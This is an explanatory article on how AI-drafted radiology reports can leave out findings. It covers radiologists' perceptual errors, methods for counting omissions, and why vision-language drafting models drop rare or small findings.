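# AI-drafted radiology reports: missed findings and the experience of the reader

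## How a radiology report is written, and where an AI draft enters

A radiology report is a written interpretation of a medical imaging examination, such as an X-ray or a CT scan (computed tomography, which images the body in cross-section), by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images. The report goes to the doctor who ordered the examination. That doctor usually hears nothing else from the radiologist, so an abnormality missing from the report may well go untreated.

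Some radiologists now start with a draft that an AI system has written from the images. They check the draft, edit it and sign the result, which is called co-authoring here. The draft may contain a finding that the radiologist would have missed, but it may also leave one out, and then the signed report may leave it out too. An omission here means a finding that is visible on the images and belongs in the report but isn't there.

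Radiologists missed findings long before AI drafts existed. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, estimated that 3–5% of the examinations radiologists report in everyday practice contain errors. A 4% rate would mean about 40 million errors a year worldwide. He wrote that in 60–80% of errors, the radiologist missed an abnormality that others could see in retrospect.

### From opening the images to signing

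When a man with a cough has a chest X-ray, the radiologist reads why his doctor ordered it, opens any earlier images for comparison, and searches the lungs, heart, bones, and the corners where fluid collects. If there is a pale, round spot in the right lung, the radiologist has to notice it, recognise that it isn't a blood vessel crossing a rib, decide whether it matters, and describe it in words that another doctor can act on. In practice, these steps overlap.

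Radiologists search only part of each image. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite a study of lung CT in which radiologists covered an average of 26% of the lung tissue, yet that portion held 75% of the nodules (small round spots, some of which are early cancers). Learning where not to look is part of becoming an expert, but it leaves some of the image unexamined in every reading, and people remember poorly which part. In an experiment with ordinary scenes, volunteers were no better at recalling where they had just looked than at guessing where someone else would have looked.

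A radiology report has two main parts. The radiologist lists what the images show, area by area, under "findings", then summarizes what matters most, what might have caused it and what to do next under "impression". *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report* (2024), from the patient site RadiologyInfo.org, gives model findings such as "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion", meaning no air and no fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Its companion guide, *All About Your Radiology Report*, includes a sample abdominal CT report in which seven of the eleven lines on anatomy record nothing wrong. Both guides tell patients that if the findings don't mention an area, the radiologist usually looked there and saw no problem. A report that misses a lung nodule can therefore read the same as a report on a healthy lung.

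Doctors dictate most clinical reports, with or without speech recognition and templates, according to the white paper *Multispecialty Enterprise Imaging Workgroup Consensus on Interactive Multimedia Reporting*. A template is a block of ready-made text with gaps. *Contextual Structured Reporting in Radiology* describes one that the radiologist inserts with a voice command. The computer fills in the date, time and user name, and the radiologist dictates the rest.

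Many templates come already filled with statements of normal findings, which the radiologist overwrites wherever the patient's findings differ. Brian Herts and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, quoted in Radiology Business, saw drawbacks in using the word "normal" alone, since patients and referring doctors would rather read that the radiologist had excluded particular conditions. Naming those conditions makes the report more useful, but it also means that the template contains specific claims before anyone has looked at the patient's images.

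In teaching hospitals, two people often work on a report in turn. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, describe this process in the emergency department of Harborview Medical Center, part of the University of Washington's health system. A trainee writes a preliminary report at any hour, and a senior radiologist later reviews both the images and the text and issues the final report. Overnight, the trainee often checks only quickly for findings that need immediate attention, and the senior radiologist fills in the rest.

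From 50 abdominal CT examinations, Sun and colleagues collected 255 edits that resolved real differences between the two reports. Most of the senior's edits (171) added something missing from the first report, and the overnight quick looks probably account for a good part of these. A radiologist who graded the edits rated 184 clinically negligible and 19 critical. Any radiologist who uses an AI draft is in the senior's position, because the text is already written and part of the job is to notice what it leaves out.

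### How a finding goes missing

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, then sorted the missed nodules by how the clinicians had looked at them. A miss was a search error if the eyes never landed on the nodule, and a recognition error if they landed briefly and moved on. It was a decision error if the clinician looked at the nodule for a long time or repeatedly but didn't report it, on the assumption that the clinician had noticed something and dismissed it. Wu and Wolfe give the shares as about 30% search, 25% recognition and 45% decision errors.

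Researchers use gaze time to distinguish recognition errors from decision errors. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that Kundel and Nodine set the cut-off at 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off may misclassify some misses. When another team asked radiologists to think aloud as they read, fewer of the misses appeared to be decision errors.

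The percentages also don't hold across reading tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in virtual fly-throughs of the colon, search errors almost vanished and most misses were failures of recognition. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer reading, found that few missed lesions had drawn no gaze at all. This is hard to reconcile with the 30% figure for search errors, and it suggests that the three-way split should be treated more as a description of mechanisms than as a set of known rates.

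A finding can also be lost from a report after the radiologist has seen it and judged it important. *Delayed Breast Cancer Diagnosis due to Automated EHR Report Error* describes such a case. A radiologist saw something on a 45-year-old woman's mammogram and entered a recommendation for further testing. The hospital's record system set every result to "normal" by default. A delay forced the radiologist out of the report before the default was changed, so the system sent the woman and her doctor a letter saying that the mammogram was normal.

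Outside the laboratory nobody tracks the reader's eyes, so reviewers have only the images and the report. Kim and Mansfield (2014) classified 1,269 errors from this evidence. *Errors in Radiology* explains that the errors came from 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses, so they don't represent routine work. The largest group, 42%, was "under-reading", in which the abnormality was visible but the report didn't mention it. This includes both nodules the reader never looked at and nodules the reader looked at but mistook for a vessel. In *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) combine under-reading with two other categories, satisfaction of search (22%) and satisfaction of report (6%), into a single class of failures to detect. By Kim and Mansfield's figures, that class makes up 70% of all errors.

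### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when the same image contains another one. They have called this "satisfaction of search" since the 1960s, on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. To measure the effect, researchers take an X-ray with a real abnormality, make a copy with a simulated nodule added, and compare how well readers detect the real abnormality in each version.

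The effect has appeared in many kinds of examination, but the explanation in its name has less support. About thirty years after the theory appeared, Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists and found that they spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Samuel and colleagues recorded shorter searches, but their readers reached the 30-second limit on more than 80% of trials, so the result is hard to interpret. In the same experiment, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In a chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe describe, very few of these second misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors.

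Adamo and colleagues set out two rival accounts of why readers who find one abnormality miss a second. In one, the first finding primes the reader to look for similar things, so they miss a dissimilar one. In the other, the first finding takes up attention and working memory needed to detect the second. Each account has some support, but neither explains all the results. Stopping early may also contribute, since people in laboratory search tasks who gave up sooner after the first target missed the second more often. But this is at best a partial explanation, because a reader who keeps searching can still look directly at the second abnormality without registering it.

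Berbaum and colleagues tried to reduce these misses with computer marks on suspicious areas and found no change, though Adamo and colleagues also point to a study with a different result. These findings bear on what any AI prompt could achieve. Satisfaction of report, the 6% category, is more like the problem an AI draft might cause. Kim and Mansfield used the term for cases where radiologists relied uncritically on an earlier report and repeated its error.

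### Marks, alerts, impressions and drafts

"AI for radiology" covers several kinds of software, which are used at different points in the work. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) treats ordering the work queue, interpreting images and generating reports as separate stages.

Some software outlines suspicious spots on the image, sometimes with a score, and the radiologist still writes the whole report. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* tested such marks with two young radiologists. With the marks, one reader's total rose from 406 findings to 449 and the other's from 452 to 502. A senior radiologist reported 600, and the software alone marked 730. These totals don't show how many of the extra findings were correct. In one patient, the software marked a small collection of fluid on the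 right that one of the young readers had missed and the senior radiologist confirmed. In another, it marked a nodule and an area of dense lung that the senior radiologist did not confirm, which makes them false findings, meaning findings that the images don't support.

Alert software screens incoming examinations for emergencies and moves likely ones to the top of the queue. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites one hospital deployment in which this cut the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a clot in the lung's arteries. The main gain is speed, but radiologists who see an alert also know that there may be something to find, so trainees lose the chance to look first without that hint.

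Other software writes the impression. The radiologist reads the images and dictates the findings, and a language model summarizes them. If the model receives only the dictated text, it can't detect a nodule that the radiologist didn't mention. It might leave a dictated finding out of the impression, but the finding would still appear in the findings section above.

Here, an AI draft means report text that a vision-language model generates from the images, often with some text as additional input. The model writes the findings and sometimes the impression before the radiologist signs the report. The draft normally covers healthy areas too. Where marking software would leave the right lung unmarked, the draft is likely to include a sentence such as "the lungs are clear".

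A template also states that the lungs are clear, but the radiologist knows that it says this for every patient and so carries no information. The statement in an AI draft depends on this patient's image. If the model is reasonably accurate, the statement is evidence that the lungs are clear, and a sensible reader will give it some weight. I think most of the difficulty with drafts starts here, because the reader will give the statement the same weight when it is wrong.

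### One radiograph, two findings

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small collection of fluid at the base of the left lung and a one-centimetre nodule high in the right lung, half hidden by the collarbone. The AI draft reports the fluid but misses the nodule: "Small left pleural effusion, lungs otherwise clear, no pneumothorax."

Without the draft, Reader A would spot the nodule, become absorbed in it and miss the fluid. With the draft, A still looks at the images first and finds the nodule. A then reads the line about fluid and looks again at the left lung base, where the fluid is easy to see once it has been pointed out. A adds the nodule to the draft, corrects "otherwise clear" and signs a report with both findings.

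Without the draft, Reader B would have found both the fluid and the nodule. B opens the draft first, checks the left lung base, agrees about the fluid and signs. The nodule could have been left out in any of the ways described above. Perhaps B never looked behind the collarbone because the draft already covered the lungs. Perhaps B looked and saw a faint density, but accepted the draft's "clear" despite some doubt. Or B meant to add a line about the nodule, took a phone call, came back to a report that looked finished and signed it. In the first two cases, B over-relied on the draft, accepting an error B would have corrected after reading the image independently.

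*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a similar hypothetical case involving a mammogram. An earlier ultrasound report and the AI system both identify a lesion in the left breast. The radiologist sees it too, stops searching, and misses a suspicious cluster of calcium specks in the right breast. As a remedy, the paper proposes using AI for independent second reads. A draft could serve that purpose for Reader A, who had formed a view before opening it, but not for Reader B, who saw the draft first and so never made an independent reading.

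The draft changed both reports, but an average over the two would show no effect, because A and B together report three of the four possible findings with or without the draft. The changes differ greatly in importance for the patient because the nodule might be an early cancer.

Reader C would have found the fluid and missed the nodule with or without the draft. C signs the same text as B, word for word. The draft caused B to miss the nodule but didn't change what C found, and the only way to tell the two cases apart is to know what each reader would have written without any AI output.

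## How omissions are counted

Researchers can count Reader B's miss only if they know the nodule was there. The signed report doesn't reveal the miss, because it reads like a report on a patient without a nodule. Researchers therefore need a reference standard, which is whatever a study treats as the truth about the images. It might be an expert panel, a later CT scan, another radiologist's report or even a second AI system. A finding missing from the reference standard can't count as an omission, however plain it is on the image.

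### Sensitivity and omissions per report

The most direct method is to have experts list the findings on each image and then check which of them appear in the report. Sensitivity is the share of listed findings that appear, and the omission rate is the share that are missing. If experts list 200 findings and the reports mention 180, sensitivity is 90% and the omission rate is 10%. Sensitivity doesn't count false findings, so a draft that named every possible disease would score 100%.

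The omission rate depends on how sure the experts must be before they count a finding. *Worthwhile or Not?*, a 2025 study of routine brain MRI, compared hospital reports with a separate expert reading for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery wall that can burst. The experts listed 71 possible aneurysms, and the hospital reports left out 67 of them, an omission rate of 94%. AI software flagged 63 of those 67, but the experts rated 34 of the 63 as unlikely to be aneurysms and only 14 as certain. A radiologist who sees an unlikely aneurysm and leaves it out may have made a reasonable choice, so the 94% overstates how much the radiologists overlooked.

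Some studies count omissions per report instead of per finding. This makes radiologists who read images from very sick patients look worse, because those patients have more findings to miss. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists marked the errors in 200 candidate reports on 50 chest X-rays. Across the whole collection, longer reports tended to have more errors, with a Kendall's tau of 0.55 (0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical). They therefore compared reports only with other reports on the same X-ray.

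Experts also disagree about what is missing. For the same paper, two board-certified radiologists independently marked omissions in two reports on each of another 100 chest X-rays, one written by a radiologist and one by an AI model. When the researchers ranked each pair of reports by omissions, the rankings based on the two radiologists' marks correlated at only 0.39 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.55). A study that relies on one expert could easily have reached a different result with another.

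### Second readings and addenda

Hospitals can't convene a panel for every examination, so they compare a sample of reports with a second radiologist's reading and grade the discrepancies. Many American hospitals use RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale. When radiologists open an earlier examination for comparison, they also score their colleague's report on it. A 1 means agreement, a 2 means an understandable miss, and a 3 means a miss a radiologist should usually avoid. An added letter shows whether the discrepancy probably mattered to the patient.

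Grading separates a missed cancer from a missed harmless cyst, which a plain omission rate doesn't do. But it measures disagreement between radiologists, so if both miss the nodule, the report gets a 1, the score for agreement. The reviewer has often read the first report too, and may miss the nodule because the report leaves it out, just as Reader B did with the draft.

The discrepancy rate depends heavily on how serious a difference must be to count. Sun and colleagues cite a large study in which about 2.6% of emergency readings contained a discrepancy serious enough to require notifying the patient's doctor. In their own RADAR collection of trainee and senior CT reports, they counted every real difference, however small, and found an average of about five per examination.

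RADAR treats the senior's final report as the truth, but the radiologist who graded the 255 edits fully agreed with only 220, rating 27 as minor or redundant and eight as wrong or unnecessary. Sun and colleagues also excluded edits about changes since an earlier scan, because nobody can verify those from a single examination. RADAR has no record of findings that both the trainee and the senior missed, because these led to no edit.

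Addenda are easier to count because the hospital's records already contain them. An addendum is a correction that a radiologist attaches to a signed report, so somebody must first discover the miss. Reader B's nodule might come to light when the patient has another scan two years later, or never. Until then, the report counts as correct. This makes addenda a poor test of AI drafts in particular. If the number falls after a hospital introduces drafts, the radiologists may be missing fewer findings, or they may be noticing fewer of their misses. A rise could mean more errors or more careful checking.

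### The enhanced detection rate

In another approach, AI software and radiologists read the same examinations separately, and experts review only the cases where the two disagree. The enhanced detection rate is the number of expert-confirmed findings that only the AI reported, divided by the number that the radiologists reported.

In *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, Russo describes a 2026 study of this kind from Northwell Health, a large American hospital network. The researchers ran aneurysm software from the company Aidoc on 3,856 CT angiograms, scans that use an injected dye to show the brain's arteries. Radiologists reported the scans as usual, without seeing the software's results. When the software and the radiologists disagreed, specialist neuroradiologists decided which was right.

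The software flagged 101 possible aneurysms that were absent from the radiologists' reports. The specialists confirmed 55 and rejected 46 as false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the software had missed. *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) quotes the study's lead author, who calls the result a "39% relative enhanced detection rate".

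The 39% can be checked against the other published figures. Let *b* be the number of aneurysms that both the software and the radiologists found. The software then found *b* + 55, the radiologists found *b* + 30, and the total known is *b* + 85. The software's published sensitivity was 84.6%, so:

(*b* + 55) / (*b* + 85) = 0.846, which gives *b* ≈ 110.

The radiologists' sensitivity of 71.8% also gives 110. So the software found 165 of the 195 known aneurysms and the radiologists found 140. 55/140 is 39%.

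The reconstruction looks sound, since the remaining figures also fit it. The software was right in 78.2% of the cases it flagged, which matches 165 correct flags and 46 false alarms. The radiologists were right in 92.7% of theirs, or 140 out of 151, so they made 11 false calls. The total is 142 disagreements, or 3.7% of the scans, which is consistent with the published agreement of "more than 96%".

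The percentage depends on the denominator. The same 55 aneurysms equal 39% of the number the radiologists found but 28% of all known aneurysms. AuntMinnie's *AI software flags missed intracranial aneurysms on CTA* covers an earlier study in which 127 of 2,617 scans showed an aneurysm, and software flagged 23 confirmed aneurysms that radiologists had missed. The researchers reported an enhanced detection rate of 23%, although 23 is 18% of 127.

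The rate also has no upper limit. In the MRI study above, the reports mentioned four of the 71 possible aneurysms and the software flagged another 63. If every possible aneurysm counted, the enhanced detection rate would be 1,575%. A high rate can mean that the software is good, that the radiologists reported very little, or that the experts accepted doubtful findings. Companies that sell AI drafts also use this measure. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' press release *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* describes expert panels that reviewed cases where the draft, the radiologist's report or both flagged a finding. This again leaves out the cases where neither did.

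### Why 39% is a potential gain

No radiologist at Northwell used the software's results, so the study measured what they could have gained. To get the full 39% gain, they would have to accept all 55 true flags and still find the 30 aneurysms that the software missed. They would also have to recognise the 46 false alarms, which make up almost half of the extra flags.

Suppose instead that radiologists accepted 44 of the 55 true flags but overlooked 10 of the 30 aneurysms the software missed, because the lack of a flag reassured them. In this invented example, the net gain would be 34 aneurysms, or 24%. The gain would also vary by type of patient. Among hospital inpatients, the software found 18 more aneurysms, with seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four more, with more false alarms than real aneurysms.

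A randomised trial can measure how much detection software actually helps radiologists. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a 2024 protocol, describes a trial in which radiologists use either real aneurysm software or a sham version. In validation, the real software detected 93% of patients with aneurysms and the sham 2%, but both raised false alarms at about the same rate, so extra alarms alone couldn't explain it if radiologists found more aneurysms with the real version. Using the sham isn't quite the same as reading alone, though, because it misses nearly every aneurysm. If the lack of an alert misleads radiologists, the comparison will make the real software look better than it is. The trial's designers have studied the sham's influence on radiologists separately.

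The same protocol gives the real software's sensitivity as 93% per patient but 87% per aneurysm. By that first measure, a patient with two aneurysms can count as detected when the software marks only one of them. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes the 55 at Northwell as cases, and if the researchers counted by case, their figures would not include a missed second aneurysm in the same patient. This gap would matter because radiologists are especially likely to miss second findings.

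### Aneurysms that both missed

The Northwell specialists reviewed only disagreements, so they did not recheck the scans that radiologists and software both called clear. There were about 3,600 of these, by the reconstruction above. If 1% of them, or 36 scans, contained an aneurysm, the radiologists' sensitivity would fall from 72% to 61%, and the software's from 85% to 71%. The enhanced detection rate would stay at 39%, because an aneurysm that both missed is in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

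We can roughly estimate how many aneurysms both the radiologists and the software missed. The software found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that the radiologists reported, or 79%. If it also found 79% of the ones they missed, then its 55 extra aneurysms imply that the radiologists missed 70, of which the software missed 15. The true number is probably higher, because a tiny aneurysm is probably hard for both to find, so they are likely to miss the same ones more often than this estimate assumes. In the MRI study, where the experts did read for all possible aneurysms, they found four that were missing from the report and that the software had also missed.

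### When the radiologist's report is the answer key

Developers of drafting models mostly use a cheaper, automated test. The model drafts a report for an old examination, and a program scores the draft by its similarity to the radiologist's original report. Older metrics such as BLEU count shared sequences of words. CheXbert compares the lists of conditions it extracts from each report, and newer metrics such as GREEN use a language model to find the differences. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of drafting models, mostly from 2021 to 2024, and at least nine of them had no human evaluation.

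These metrics can't detect what the radiologist missed. Reader C, for example, misses the nodule with or without a draft. The draft and C's report both say "lungs otherwise clear", so the draft gets full marks. If a better model's draft mentioned the nodule, C's report would still omit it. The metric would then count the nodule as a false finding and lower the draft's score, even though it was the one finding that would have helped the patient.

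The Northwell numbers show the approximate size of this effect. If the researchers had treated the radiologists' reports as the truth, the radiologists would have had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. All 101 of the software's extra flags would have counted as false, including the 55 real aneurysms. The share of its flags counted as correct would have dropped from 78% to 52%, and its measured sensitivity from 85% to 73%.

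Comparing a draft with the radiologist's final report is a less reliable way to count omissions if the radiologist started from that draft, because its omissions can pass into the final report. A hospital that scored drafts by how little radiologists changed them would give high scores to drafts whose omissions nobody noticed.

Several of these metrics handle omissions badly even when the radiologist's report contains the finding. Schwartz and colleagues took pairs of ReXVal reports on the same X-ray and checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the report in which the radiologists had marked fewer errors, which would happen half the time by chance.

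| Metric | What it compares | Agreement on false findings | Agreement on omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Shared word sequences | 42.2% | 49.1% |
| RadGraph-F1 | Findings and the relations between them | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| RadFact | Whether one report's statements follow from the other | 76.9% | 55.8% |
| GREEN | Errors counted by a language model | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | Errors counted by a language model | 77.7% | 68.7% |
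| RadRef | The report and the image | 69.8% | 70.2% |

On omissions, BLEU-4, RadGraph-F1 and RadFact are statistically no better than guessing, even though RadFact is among the best on false findings.

### Scoring a report against the image

RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues' proposed metric, does not need the radiologist's report. A vision-language model estimates from the X-ray the probability that each of 69 findings is present. It answers two opposite questions about each finding, such as whether there is fluid and whether the chest is free of fluid, and the program averages the answers. If the model tends to answer yes to everything, its estimates end up near 50% and count for little. A second model describes the X-ray five times without being prompted about particular findings, and findings that it mentions repeatedly get a higher probability.

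A language model then sorts the draft's statements by whether they assert a finding, deny it or leave it unmentioned. If *p* is the estimated probability that the finding is present, the draft scores as follows:

- *p* − 0.75 if it asserts the finding
- 0.25 − *p* if it denies the finding
- 0 if it doesn't mention the finding

When *p* is 0.80 for fluid around the lung, a draft that reports the fluid earns 0.05, and one that denies it loses 0.55. A draft that doesn't mention the fluid misses the credit, so it scores lower than one that reports it but higher than one that denies it. AI drafts can also deny findings through general phrases like "lungs are clear," which RadRef converts into denials of the findings they exclude. The program weights each result by its relevance to the patient's symptoms and by the certainty of the estimate, then divides the total by the highest score available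 for that X-ray.

RadRef can register a finding that both the draft and the radiologist left out, but only if its own image model detects it. A faint nodule behind the collarbone, for example, may well be hard to detect for both that model and the one that wrote the draft. The metric also ignores which side a finding is on, how severe it is and whether it has changed. Agreement on omissions depends a good deal on RadRef's list of findings, and fell from 70.2% to 55.7% when Schwartz and colleagues switched to a different medical vocabulary.

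In a reader study of 100 AI-written reports, RadRef's omission ranking agreed with the first radiologist's 64% of the time and with the second's 53% of the time. The two radiologists' counts predicted each other's rankings 63% to 66% of the time, so there was no firm standard for judging any metric. All the X-rays came from one public collection, which the image models may have trained on.

### Asking a language model what is missing

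A hospital could also have a second language model check each draft for gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this kind of checking on AI-written notes of medical consultations. The lead author is affiliated with a company, Composo. The notes aren't radiology reports, but they suit this test because the consultation transcript contains everything they should record.

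The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. They removed a fact from one note in 298 pairs, and added or altered a fact in the other 202. They then tested eight ways of asking a language model to compare a note with its transcript, and checked how often the flawed note scored lower than the clean one. It did in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where chance would give 50%. When the model was given one note at a time, as it would be in a clinic, none of the eight methods flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than notes without errors.

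Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether a note is complete has nothing to look up, because an omitted fact leaves no text in the note. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers changed how often the models flagged notes overall, but did not make them much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method caught 37% of notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6% of clean ones. Removing a fact's main statement generally went undetected if the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

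The method should carry over only partly to radiology. A language model can list the facts in a transcript by reading it, but a nodule on an X-ray has to be found before it can be listed, and finding it is the original problem. RadRef's fixed list of 69 findings is one way around this, with the limits described above.

Fox and colleagues also found a familiar problem in the clinician-written notes that usually serve as the reference standard. They compared 98 of these notes, from two public collections, with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections, and missing facts were the most common kind in the collection for which they give a breakdown. Scoring an AI system against such notes does not penalize it for leaving out what the clinician left out.

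RADAR includes a test in which an AI model receives a real CT scan, the trainee's report and a proposed edit. The model must judge whether the scan supports the edit, how serious the discrepancy is and what type of edit it is. To catch models that agree too readily, Sun and colleagues added 203 plausible but false edits. On the mixture of real and false edits, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, correctly judged whether the scan supported the edit at most 69% of the time, and it got all three judgements right for at most 34% of edits. On the real edits alone, always answering "agree" would have been right 86% of the time, but no model reached 80%.

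Checking a proposed edit is also easier than looking for omissions without a hint, as Reader B had to, because an edit that adds a missed finding shows the model what to look for.

### The omission rate of a co-authored report

Sensitivity can be measured for a draft and for a radiologist working alone, but neither figure gives the omission rate of the report that the radiologist signs after editing the draft. That depends on two things the reader might do. When the draft omits a finding, the reader may miss it too. When the draft includes a true finding, the reader may wrongly delete it. Together these give:

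P(signed report omits the finding) = P(draft omits it) × P(reader misses it, given that the draft omits it) + P(draft includes it) × P(reader deletes it, given that the draft includes it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the draft omits 15% of true findings and the reader deletes 2% of those it includes. Out of 1,000 true findings, the draft omits 150 and includes 850, of which the reader deletes 17. The final report is missing those 17 plus any of the 150 that the reader doesn't catch.

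| Share of the draft's omissions that the reader also misses | Omission rate of the signed report |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 7.7% |
| 55% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 12.2% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

A senior radiologist who misses 10% of findings unaided will sign worse reports with the draft than without it if they miss more than about 55% of the findings it omits. Deletions lose 1.7% of findings, so the senior can miss another 8.3% before the total reaches 10%. The draft omits 15% of findings, and 8.3% is about 55% of that.

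A junior who misses 25% of findings unaided can't do worse overall with the draft, because even one who adds nothing to it misses only 16.7%. The draft may still lead juniors to miss particular findings they would have caught on their own, and those may be the important ones. A junior who accepts the whole draft also keeps all of its true findings but signs off on its false ones, which the formula doesn't count.

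If the draft omitted less than about 8% of findings and the deletion rate stayed at 2%, the senior couldn't do worse overall either, even by missing everything the draft omitted.

The findings that the AI omits may be harder than average, for people as well as for software, so the 55% break-even point may leave less margin than the senior's usual 10% miss rate suggests. Suppose the senior would miss 30% of the omitted findings unaided. The break-even point is still 55%, so the draft does more harm than good once it causes the senior to miss more than another 25% of them.

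The Northwell study can't show how hard those findings are to detect, because it didn't count aneurysms that both the software and the radiologists missed. The software missed 30 of the 195 known aneurysms, or 15%, and the radiologists found all 30. But the researchers knew about those 30 only because the radiologists had reported them, so the result doesn't show that radiologists catch everything the software misses.

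## What AI drafts leave out before anyone edits them

The senior radiologist in the example above worked from a draft that omitted 15% of true findings. Real drafting models' omission rates vary by type of finding. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked AI drafts against CT scans of the same patients. Lingshu, a medical model from Alibaba, omitted 13% of the enlarged hearts and 99% of the lung nodules and masses. Part of that difference comes from how these models work.

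### From an image to a sentence

A drafting model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, a language model, which writes the text, and a module that connects them. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, describe the steps in MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic:

1. Software shrinks the X-ray to 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into a grid of 37 by 37 squares.
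2. The vision encoder converts each of the 1,369 squares into a list of numbers.
3. The connecting module translates these lists into the form in which the language model takes in words.
4. The language model combines them with the side view, the previous image and report, and the reason for the examination. It then writes the findings one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one.

If the image covers about 40 centimetres of the patient, each square covers about one centimetre, and Reader B's nodule would fill roughly one of the 1,369 squares.

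Before each token, the language model calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

P(report | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | image, word 1) × P(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the reports that radiologists wrote. The training objective has no separate term for whether a finding is present. The model therefore estimates what a radiologist would have written about a similar image, which usually, but not always, matches what the image shows.

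Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of faint pale spots on images are nodules and that radiologists report 70% of those. Then 42% of the training reports on such images mention a nodule. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly and always writes the most likely text will omit every nodule, even though the radiologists omitted only 30% of them. If the radiologists had reported every nodule, 60% of the reports would have mentioned one, and the model would have mentioned them too. Wording can further favor omission, because the 42% may be split between "nodule", "nodular opacity" and "rounded density", while normal reports tend to repeat the same few phrases.

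In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) used two ways of choosing words in Flamingo-CXR, an earlier Google model. By default, the model kept the three most probable partial reports as it wrote and output the most probable final report. To plot its accuracy, the researchers had it write 250 varied reports on each image and counted how many named each condition. An effusion (fluid around the lung) could appear in 80 of those 250 reports and still be absent from the one draft a radiologist would see.

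### Why findings drop out

Much of the models' training data describes normal findings. More than 90% of the Indian images that Tanno and colleagues used for training came from healthy cases. At the Mayo Clinic, about 300,000 reports had findings sections of four words or fewer, which the researchers took to be normal. They replaced each one with a standard text: "The lungs are clear. Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." The model therefore learned to rule out specific abnormalities from statements that no radiologist had dictated.

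Models sometimes repeat wording common in their training reports without support from the image. Lim and colleagues gave each of their models a single X-ray with no history or earlier images. Reviewers still found information that a single X-ray could not supply, such as a comparison with a previous examination, in 17.4% of their ratings of MAIRA-2, the predecessor of MAIRA-X, and 11.0% of their ratings of Lingshu. A model that writes "unchanged" without an earlier image may also write "no effusion" only because the phrase is common in its training reports, though this is an inference.

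There is better evidence that AI drafts miss findings because they are rare in the training data, since developers have changed the balance of that data and observed the effects. Tanno and colleagues gave abnormal cases more weight, so that in a collection that is 90% healthy, each abnormal case counts nine times as much as a healthy one. They also trained the model to classify images as normal or abnormal, and found that this made its reports more sensitive. Sharma and colleagues doubled the number of training examples with misplaced lines and tubes, such as a feeding tube in the airway, and the model's scores on misplacement improved.

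Neither remedy fully solved the problem. Giving abnormal cases more weight does little for a condition that is rare even among them. Fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) appeared in only 0.19% of the Indian training cases, or about 475 images, and Flamingo-CXR agreed with the expert panel on oedema less often than two comparison radiologists did. On enlarged hearts and effusions, which are common, it performed about as well as the radiologists or better. MAIRA-X scored 80 out of 100 on whether lines and tubes were in the right place, but 41 on the misplaced ones alone.

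Models may omit findings because radiologists omitted them from the training reports, but this is less certain. In a blind review, Sharma and colleagues found at least one error in 15% of the Mayo Clinic's original reports, and they argue that these errors limit how well any model trained on the reports can perform. The pale-spot example shows how a model could learn to omit findings. To test this explanation, someone would have to train a second copy of the model on corrected reports and compare the two.

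The argument that AI drafts tend to omit small findings is also mostly conjecture. Flamingo-CXR received one-megapixel images, reduced from originals of about four megapixels, and the shrinking could erase a faint nodule. Standard training also weights every word of a report equally, so it penalizes a mistake about a nodule no more than a mistake about a normal heart. Tanno and colleagues chose the version of their model with the best CIDEr score, which measures shared wording. That choice could have excluded a version that omitted fewer findings but used less familiar phrasing.

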